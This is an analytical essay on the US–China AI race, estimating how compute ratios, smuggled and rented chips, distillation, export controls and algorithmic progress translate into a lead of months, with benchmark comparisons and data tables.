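The developer with less compute falls nearly six months further behind every year, even while the gap in loss is closing. Whether it is catching up therefore depends on whether the lead is measured in time or in loss.

A rival state's budget grows too, so it isn't meek in this sense. The lead in months stays the same if the rival's budget grows as fast as the leader's, and lengthens by less than six months a year if it grows more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues still apply their conclusion to countries, and suggest that in the long run no entity can keep a large advantage just by having more capital. That follows if the advantage means a difference in loss, but an advantage in time could last as long as the difference in spending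 does.

Gundlach and colleagues say their data are inconclusive about whether the predicted convergence is happening. They had to use parameter counts as a rough substitute for training compute, and developers disclose those counts only for openly released models. On the exam MMLU-Pro, the difference between small models and the best ones seemed to stay constant or grow. It was largest in 2023 and 2024, whereas they had predicted a peak around 2027 for models of the size they examined.

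They did find fast convergence when they compared the best models with those that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens to use. Running costs fall at least ninefold a year in the estimates they rely on, and a user who can run a model ten times larger gets one that took about a hundred times the compute to train. But somebody else has to train that model and make it available, so a state without access to the leader's models doesn't benefit in the same way.

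The paper's exceptions cover much of what states care about. Gundlach and colleagues attribute convergence to all models approaching the same fixed target, the distribution of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns from, so there may be no fixed target to converge on. Models with nearly the same average loss can also differ greatly in ability. For example, few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them. In the paper's model, the advantage of a big budget also lasts longer on tasks that need several right answers in a row.

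The last exception is contests, for which Gundlach and colleagues cite Jones's work on Hex. In a random-number contest that reproduces Jones's result, a player with 16 times as many draws as the opponent wins 16 games out of 17, however many draws the opponent has.

### Where the 16 and the 13 months come from

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated that the top American labs have access to roughly 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past, IFP concluded that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.

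The formula also gives 13 months if effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year. It is consistent with IFP's estimate for distillation too. IFP thinks distillation recovers about half of the 13 months for Chinese labs, which 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with a podcast on AI, equates with giving them four times as many chips. A fourfold increase is two doublings, half of the four needed to close a 16-fold gap.

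The measured lead is shorter. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The 13-month estimate is for a world in which Chinese labs couldn't learn from American models, so nobody can check it directly. Its accuracy depends on the compute ratio and growth rate used to calculate it, and published ratios for the United States and China differ by a factor of ten.

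### Which chips to count

Most of that disagreement comes from counting different things. The lowest national figures cover all advanced AI chips in each country. Just Security cites an October 2025 analysis by the US Federal Reserve, which put 74% of the world's high-end AI compute in the United States and 14% in China, a ratio of a little over five. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had estimated nearly the same split for 2024, at 75% and 15%. Under the formula, a ratio of five gives a lead of between seven and eight months.

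The national totals include chips used for other work, and count them by location or owner rather than by user. IFP's ratio of 16 covers the labs that build the leading models. It counts the foreign chips that Chinese labs rent, so it would rise if they lost access to them. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on such rentals. The article also cited a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had delayed releases for lack of chips. If the ratio doubled to 32, the formula would add three months to the American lead.

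The highest figures count only new production. IFP estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Most of that range comes from whether the count uses 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. The American advantage looks larger with 4-bit arithmetic because Nvidia's Blackwell chips do more operations per second on 4-bit numbers. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio of American to Chinese production at about 50. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares only the two main chip designers and estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

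A production ratio is a poor measure of the chips that Chinese companies already own or can still import. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, an IFP paper by Adamson, Khan and colleagues, calculates that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned exports and nobody smuggled any chips. If Washington instead approved the B30A, a less powerful version of Blackwell for the Chinese market, the paper calculates that the United States would obtain less than four times as much.

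New sales quickly change the total stock of compute, because the computing power of AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the last 12 months of sales make up 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold. If the United States started with five times as much compute as China and then added 31 times as much as China did over one year, the ratio would rise to about ten. Under the formula, that would extend the US lead by three months.

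| What the estimate counts | Ratio | Source | Lead if g = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high-end AI compute, by country | about 5 | Federal Reserve, cited by Just Security | 8 months |
| Compute available to the top labs | 16 | IFP, cited by ChinaTalk | 13 months |
| AI compute produced in 2026, without exports or smuggling | 21–49 | IFP | 14–18 months |

The months in the last row would apply only if production stayed that unequal for long enough to determine the total.

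### One project or many

Even a correct national compute ratio can mislead, because how good the best model is depends on how much compute a single project can use. The AI Futures Project pointed out in 2025 that chips in both the United States and China were split among many companies. It estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%.

In the group's scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and puts 10% of the world's compute, out of its national 15%, into one project. American chips stay spread across projects, the largest of which has 15–20% of the world's compute. The United States still has five times as much compute as China, but its leading project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's. Under the formula, this smaller ratio gives a lead of two or three months instead of seven or eight. The scenario has China three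 to six months behind through 2028.

Pooling could thus cancel more than half of the lead implied by the national totals. A company with 1% of the world's compute would gain about 11 months by joining a project with 10%. But a country can pool its chips only once, and the leader can do it too. If the United States also put two thirds of its chips into one project, the ratio would go back to five.

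China doesn't seem to have pooled its chips so far, since Epoch AI was still comparing six leading Chinese AI firms in October 2026. The same month, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reported that each of America's tech giants has a larger number of advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. If that is right, the Chinese companies would have fewer advanced chips than any one of these giants even if they all merged, although the giants use many of their chips for cloud customers.

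A follower can also concentrate its chips on one training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have less effect on individual runs than on a whole AI ecosystem. In a hypothetical example, the leader has 16 units of compute and uses 10% of them for its main training run, while the follower has one unit and uses 80% of it. The leader's run gets 1.6 units and the follower's gets 0.8, a ratio of two. With equally good methods, the follower's model would be only about three months behind.

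Putting nearly everything into one run leaves the follower with 0.2 units for experiments and customers, while the leader has 14.4, or 72 times as much. The follower then has little compute for finding better methods and depends on others to discover them. It also can't serve many customers, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that revenue from AI products should help pay for further research and development. The ratio for all compute is therefore a better guide to whether the follower can keep up than the ratio for a single run, which indicates how good its next model might be.

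### Looking back and looking ahead

The leads calculated so far measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present performance. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking lead from a forward-looking one, the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The forward-looking lead is a forecast that depends on the follower's future chips, talent and methods. In the formula, g is the leader's past growth for the backward-looking lead and the follower's future growth for the forward-looking lead. The two leads are equal only if the leader and follower grow at the same steady rate.

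Estimates of the American lead can vary widely depending on how it is measured. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, for which the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of about 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). American models had reached that score about five months earlier, or six months earlier if one compares fitted trend lines. The best American model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, had an estimated score of 161. If the Chinese trend line holds, Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview came out. Using the trend lines for the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, that gap would be just under nine months.

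Most of the difference arises because Mythos Preview was so far above the earlier American trend. The backward-looking lead is measured from when the leader passed the follower's present level, so such a jump doesn't affect it until the follower nears the new level. The forward-looking lead would also be six weeks longer if it were counted from when Anthropic's staff could first use Mythos Preview rather than from its release.

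People often treat the two leads as interchangeable. 80,000 Hours reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months ago. It then tells readers to expect Chinese AI to raise the same worries as today's strongest American AI about six months later. On scaling01's trend lines, China would match Mythos Preview two to five months later than that.

A change in growth would also make the backward-looking and forward-looking leads differ. Suppose the leader has 16 times the follower's compute and growth suddenly falls from thirteenfold to fourfold a year in both countries. The backward-looking lead is still 13 months, because it depends on past growth, but the follower now needs 24 months to reach the leader's present level. Now suppose instead that the leader's compute stops growing while the follower's continues to grow thirteenfold a year. The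 forward-looking lead falls by a month every month, but the backward-looking lead stays at 13 months until the follower catches up. A government that watched only the backward-looking lead would get no warning that the gap was closing.

Both leads also depend on the test. If effective compute were all that separated two countries, every test on which scores keep improving with compute would give the same lead. For Kimi K3, scaling01 found a backward-looking lead of only a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems. On the ECI, the lead was about five months. On FrontierMath, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. K3 had therefore come much closer to the frontier in some kinds of work than in others, which a difference in compute alone can't explain.

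## Why are Chinese models only months behind with far less compute?

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about two months to a year, and they vary widely even for a single model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, scored as high on the Artificial Analysis index as an American model only 2.2 months older, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report also suggested a lag of about two months. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and put the lag at eight months.

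### Two months or eight?

CAISI compared 35 models by a method much like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. In mathematics V4 Pro had nearly caught up, scoring 96% or 97% on three tests where GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. It did much worse on tests that developers can't easily train for. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that the gap is steady on the Artificial Analysis index but widening on CAISI's chart. Still, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, while DeepSeek had a strong incentive to pick flattering ones.

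Other private tests also show larger gaps. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Tveit Ihle suspects that Chinese labs teach to the test, possibly without meaning to. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (or Z.ai) released in June 2026, only partly fits this pattern. It was a full year behind on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about common sense, but it beat the two-month-old GPT-5.5 on a test of office work that Artificial Analysis published after GLM-5.2's release.

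Percentages are close to useless for measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones. Stanford University put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Arena ratings work like chess ratings and have no natural zero. At ratings of around 1,500, 2.7% is about 40 points, so users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing any votes. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) attributes its figure, which is for June, to Bloomberg Intelligence. But that same month, Claude Fable 5 was about 17% ahead of GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index.

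The measured lag also depends on the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Open-weight models, which include most Chinese models, are those whose parameters anyone can download. GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older on short tasks, but on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a lag of four months on cyber tasks and six months overall.

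These results predate the jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April, which Chinese developers then had to match. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, still performed well below the newest American models on hacking tasks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Epoch AI's average lag of seven months covers the period since 2023, and every frontier model since then has been American. For open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch AI gives an average lag of only four months, but also an average gap of 8 ECI points. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Open-weight models may therefore take much longer than four months to reach the current frontier.

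Tom's Hardware reported that by late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. This comparison may exaggerate how much the gap had widened since the summer, because Artificial Analysis had just changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The same article cites an Epoch AI estimate that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article's headline figure of up to nine months is a projection.

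All of these comparisons use release dates. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead. As of December 2026, that lead seems to be about seven months for released models and about nine when unreleased models are included.

### How much is there to explain?

It is tempting to conclude from such a short lag that extra compute no longer buys much. But a lag in months can't show that, because it doesn't depend on how steep the scaling curve is. A short lag shows only that the follower's effective compute is closer to the leader's than the number of chips suggests. With R for the compute ratio and g for yearly growth, as before, a lag of T years means that the follower gets more out of each operation by a factor of

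R / g^T

The table uses g = 13, as before, and two estimates of R. The lower comes from Epoch AI, which found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The higher is IFP's estimate for the top labs.

| Lag | Efficiency advantage if R = 7 | Efficiency advantage if R = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 7 months | 1.6 | 3.6 |
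| 9 months | 1.0 | 2.3 |

With the national ratio and a nine-month lag, the lag accounts for the whole compute gap. With IFP's ratio of 16, Chinese labs get two to four times as much out of their compute as American labs do, which is a lot but far less than 16 times. If growth were slower, the lag would account for less of the gap. At fourfold annual growth, a seven-month lag and a ratio of 16 imply that Chinese labs get seven times as much out of their compute.

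Chinese companies behave as if compute matters. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the country's total compute. Some of the evidence comes from customs records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Without the smuggled chips, the American compute advantage would be 1.5 times as large, which would add about two months to China's lag under the formula.

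Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad. Moonshot and Alibaba rely on this more than others, Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). So a good part of the compute behind Chinese models is American hardware that the US government never intended them to have.

Export controls are only part of the reason for the compute shortage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to a congressional committee that Chinese labs, especially startups, also lack capital. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

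### Copying methods

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could make up the difference. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. Ho considers whether the follower could invent better methods than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. These approaches would help only if they raised the follower's efficiency more than the leader's, because doubling both would leave the leader's tenfold advantage unchanged.

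Methods spread quickly. A small academic team with little public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

Ho still doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would make further progress in that time. Copying can also help both sides, since American labs can read Chinese papers. And MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy everything they needed.

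Copying can't explain the efficiency advantage in the table, because the formula already assumes that the follower gets every new method as soon as the leader does. Perfect copying would only bring a Chinese lab up to that assumption, and slow copying would leave it further behind. A follower can gain more by waiting for prices to fall. ChinaTalk points out that American labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which sellers offer more widely and far more cheaply some months later.

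### Copying outputs

Distillation lets a follower learn from a better model, which the leader can't do because no better model exists. American labs have to find good solutions through RL, where a model learns very little per token. A follower can train directly on the successful attempts and learn something from every token. Hindustan Times reports that American firms now use more than half their compute for RL-related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, so distillation can save a follower a lot of compute.

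*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the practice stopped, describes four ways to use a stronger model to train another. The stronger model can write new training material, reveal its reasoning, clean existing data, or grade the other model's attempts during RL. In each case, part of the computation runs on American chips. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that labs do it mainly for the data. CNAS points out that China has fewer companies that sell expert-made training data and RL environments, so Chinese labs have more reason to get them from American models.

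Ho's figures come from an experiment in which DeepSeek trained Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 models on about 4 billion tokens from its own reasoning model, R1.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
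| R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to match an ordinary model by several orders of magnitude. On GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge, it reduced it only severalfold. One shouldn't generalize from a single test, since the distilled 7-billion-parameter model reached 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA.

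For broader abilities, Ho relies on rougher comparisons. The American open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, and distillation was only one of the reasons. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes compute go several times further, but not ten times. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) adds that the result depends on the copier's compute as well as the number of outputs it can get, so a lab with few chips can't make full use of a huge set of outputs.

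IFP's estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, a fourfold gain, falls within Ho's range. But the evidence is thin, because IFP calibrated the estimate on experiments like DeepSeek's, which trained much smaller models on a strong model's outputs and whose results depended heavily on the benchmark.

Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives a figure close to the measured lag, but this is weaker evidence for distillation than it looks, because better engineering would produce the same lag. If the true lag is nine months, the total efficiency advantage is only 2.3-fold. A fourfold gain from distillation would then mean that Chinese labs are otherwise less efficient than American ones, which is possible but which nobody has shown.

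Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly told Hindustan Times that the gap, which the article puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. To measure the effect properly, a lab would have to train the same model twice, with and without distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Without such an experiment, people look for indirect evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites the model's weakness in cyber tasks as support for the distillation allegations. But CNAS, which has no wish to play down distillation, concedes that Chinese developers would get similarly uneven scores if they had simply put their limited resources into the most profitable skills.

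In July, Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, told staff that the company would not use distillation and admitted that this was causing it to fall behind. This is one company's experience, and other things may have slowed ByteDance down, but Zhang had no obvious reason to say so if it were untrue.

### The case for Chinese efficiency

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are among the good reasons to take this kind of claim seriously.

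| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b (US) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 scored five points more than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with the same compute, in nearly the same month. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly above Grok 4 with just over 1% of the compute. DeepSeek's scores rose from 142 in May 2025 to 146 in December, about 60% of the frontier's usual pace, while its training compute stayed near 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

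China also has skilled researchers and original ideas. More than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that more and more of those who studied in China are staying there to work. Besides GRPO, DeepSeek invented MLA, which cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Having less compute may even help labs innovate, because trying an unusual design in a small training run risks far less money than in a large one. Even Anthropic, which campaigns against distillation, lists talent among the reasons that Chinese labs have stayed close behind.

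Distillation also leaves a lab with much of the work still to do. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Ho cites, argues that reasoning well across many environments takes large-scale RL, so a follower has to build the software and run the training itself. And GLM-5.2 did well on an exam that didn't exist during its training, so its score is hard to attribute to training for the test.

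This is strong evidence that Chinese labs train efficiently, but weaker evidence that they are more inventive than their rivals. The table counts only the compute used to train each model itself. If a model learned from Claude or ChatGPT, the table leaves out the compute that Anthropic and OpenAI used to train those models. Some of the American models are also poor benchmarks for efficiency. Grok 4 was notoriously wasteful, and OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to be cheap to run. The uncertainty ranges for Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b also overlap.

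The comparison between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 is more useful. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the compute but came out nearly six months later. Forethought estimates that better methods triple efficiency every year, which would account for a factor of 1.7 over that time. Kimi K2.5 also scored two ECI points lower, which is worth a factor of about 1.4. After both adjustments, Kimi K2.5 is still nearly five times as efficient as GPT-5, if the speculative compute figure for GPT-5 is right. That is more than IFP credits to distillation alone, but the difference is well within the error of the estimates.

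Ho expects compute-rich labs to innovate faster, if anything. They can run more experiments, and some methods, like the Transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute in larger runs. These labs also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. And since Chinese labs publish so much, other labs can usually use their best ideas soon afterward.

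Efficient training doesn't guarantee cheap use either. Hindustan Times cites a study by Du Zheng of Georgia Tech and coauthors in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model to get roughly the same result. But CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests.

### The squeeze of late 2026

In the second half of 2026, American companies and the US government began cutting off the outputs and the chips, which is a rough test of these explanations.

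Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to spot extraction attempts. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. It says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90–99% less data. OpenAI says testers who tried to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time before its changes and less than 1% of the time afterwards.

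Even a 99% cut may leave a lot of data. One percent of 180 million messages is 1.8 million, more than twice the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1. A 90% cut would leave 18 million, more than the 16 million exchanges with three Chinese companies that Anthropic reported in February as an alarming campaign. However, matching a frontier model takes far more data than improving a small one.

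Chinese labs also have ways around the new defences. ChinaTalk describes Chinese resellers who offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Some of these resellers also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide a coding agent's steps, because the agent often runs its tools on the customer's own machine. Chinese labs can copy those steps, test the resulting code and continue with their own RL. A source told Reuters that Moonshot has meanwhile turned to models from Google and Meta (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times).

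A US Commerce Department rule of November 19 requires a licence for data centres outside the United States that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The threshold is roughly the equivalent of 750 H100s, compared with the 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. Operators that already provided such services have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, and the department will decide case by case, so few Chinese labs can have felt the rule's full effect yet.

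Reports of delays followed within days. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of Reuters' unnamed sources partly blamed the delay on the new defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size.

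Moonshot has released a major model every six months, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign compute. A source expects Kimi K4 around mid-2027. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information.

These reports fit the view that Chinese labs depend on American models and chips, but they are weak evidence so far. The chip rule was too new to explain why a model due in November was late. The distillation defences could explain the delay, but big models often run late for other reasons. SpaceXAI's Grok 5 is even later, even though SpaceXAI has no shortage of chips.

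Chinese chips won't fill the compute gap soon, since Huawei makes less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT will do 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Huawei's systems can stay reliable through long training runs.

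### What to look for in 2027

If the restrictions hold, the explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation for the short lag | Expected lag in 2027 | Clearest sign |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute buys little | Stays near seven months | Labs that lose rented chips keep pace with labs that don't |
| Distillation | Grows towards 13 months | Chinese coding agents slip first, and ByteDance gains on its Chinese rivals |
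| Smuggled and rented American chips | Grows by about three months for each doubling of the compute ratio | Moonshot and Alibaba slip more than DeepSeek and Zhipu |
| Home-grown efficiency | Stays near seven months | Chinese models keep beating American ones of equal compute without American data |

The effects should also arrive at different times. Chan told VOA that the measures against distillation will affect intermediate releases first, because those depend mostly on post-training. The loss of foreign chips will matter more for the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If a lab faced both problems, with distillation stopped entirely and the compute ratio doubled to 32, the formula would give a lag of 16 months.

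The lag couldn't jump to 16 months at once, because it would grow by only one month per month even if Chinese progress stopped completely. If Chinese labs advanced at half the American pace from December 2026, a lag of seven months would take a year to reach 13. Release dates will add noise, because the lag grows until a new Chinese model arrives and then drops. One winter of poor Chinese results, or a very successful launch of Kimi K4, would therefore be weak evidence of where the lag is heading.

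The most informative result would be a Chinese flagship model trained entirely on Chinese chips, which Chan calls the real benchmark. If it came out within seven months of its American equivalent while the defences against distillation were working, it would be hard to argue that Chinese labs merely borrow from American ones. If it were more than a year behind, the cause could be Huawei's hardware, the lack of distilled training data, or both. ByteDance could help distinguish these causes because it has already given up distillation. The new defences should affect it little, so a widening gap between ByteDance and the American frontier would suggest that chips were the cause.

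## Do better methods and automated research make a compute lead grow?

The lead formula assumes that better methods reach both countries at once and help them equally. A leader would do better than the formula suggests if the best methods needed a lot of compute, or if it could keep them secret. It might also do better if AI systems took over the research, since the country with the best AI could then find new methods fastest.

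### Threefold a year or sixtyfold?

Researchers measure a better method by the compute it saves. The classic estimate, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months (as recounted in Gundlach, Fogelson et al., *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). That is a 2.8-fold saving each year, or about 22,000-fold over the decade.

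Methods improved as budgets grew over those years, so it is hard to tell which made the models better. According to Gundlach and colleagues, one critic argues that correcting for this might cut the total gain by a factor of about ten.

In their later paper on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues separated compute from methods with a simple equation:

C = k·ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Models in one family use the same methods, so differences in their capability come from compute alone. k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year's rise through compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

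The estimate depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 models, Ho and colleagues get a k of 0.20 and efficiency growth of fourfold a year. With Llama 3.1, k is 0.12 and efficiency grows twentyfold a year. When k is lower, compute appears to help less, so methods account for more of the progress in the equation. The full range is one- to fiftyfold a year. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

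Estimates are higher still for the catch-up rate, which is how fast the compute needed to match an already achieved score falls. For models from 2023 to 2025, they range from 16-fold to about 60-fold a year. These estimates are shaky, since the same calculation gives twofold at one score and 30,000-fold at another. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower knows the goal is reachable and can use distillation or longer reasoning to get there. The lead formula requires the leader's own rate of progress, so the catch-up rate doesn't belong in it.

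### Methods that need a big budget

All these estimates assume that a method is worth the same at every scale. Gundlach, who also led the work on "meek" models, and colleagues tested this assumption. They trained small Transformers, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and swapped out one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) or the way the model keeps track of word order. Most of these changes saved less than half the compute. Together with the Transformer design, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as training an LSTM, a type of network many language models used before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements, the total stayed below 100, far below 22,000.

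Much of the missing gain appeared only at scale. The LSTM needed about eight times the Transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If this trend is extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the Transformer's advantage grows to 352-fold. The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else together multiplies it by only 2.6, for a total of about 3,400. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same years might be only twentyfold, which is less than the improvement in chips.

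That is a very long extrapolation from models with under 30 million parameters, and the exact multipliers depend on how steeply the LSTM's loss falls, but the pattern is still informative. An optimizer that saves the same share of compute at every size helps every lab that uses it about equally, while a design like the Transformer, which saves a larger share at larger sizes, helps the lab with the biggest budget most.

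The earlier estimate of a 13-month lead, for a sixteenfold compute advantage, counts gains from better methods as progress for both sides. But if all the measured gains came from designs that both countries already know and whose benefits grow with scale, the follower can advance only by using more chips. The lead is then the 24 months calculated earlier for growth in training compute alone.

The true figure is probably closer to 13 months. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and Chinese labs have since got good results from training runs below 10²⁵ FLOP, so at least some recent methods don't need huge amounts of compute.

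### Finding a method takes compute too

A lab also needs chips to find out which methods work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that published their accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Left for everything else |
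|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. OpenAI spent 24 times as much on these as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax, and did so earlier.

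A follower that copies what works should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of its budget into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Much of MiniMax's higher share also comes from a video model. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because the data cover only three companies and the error bars are wide.

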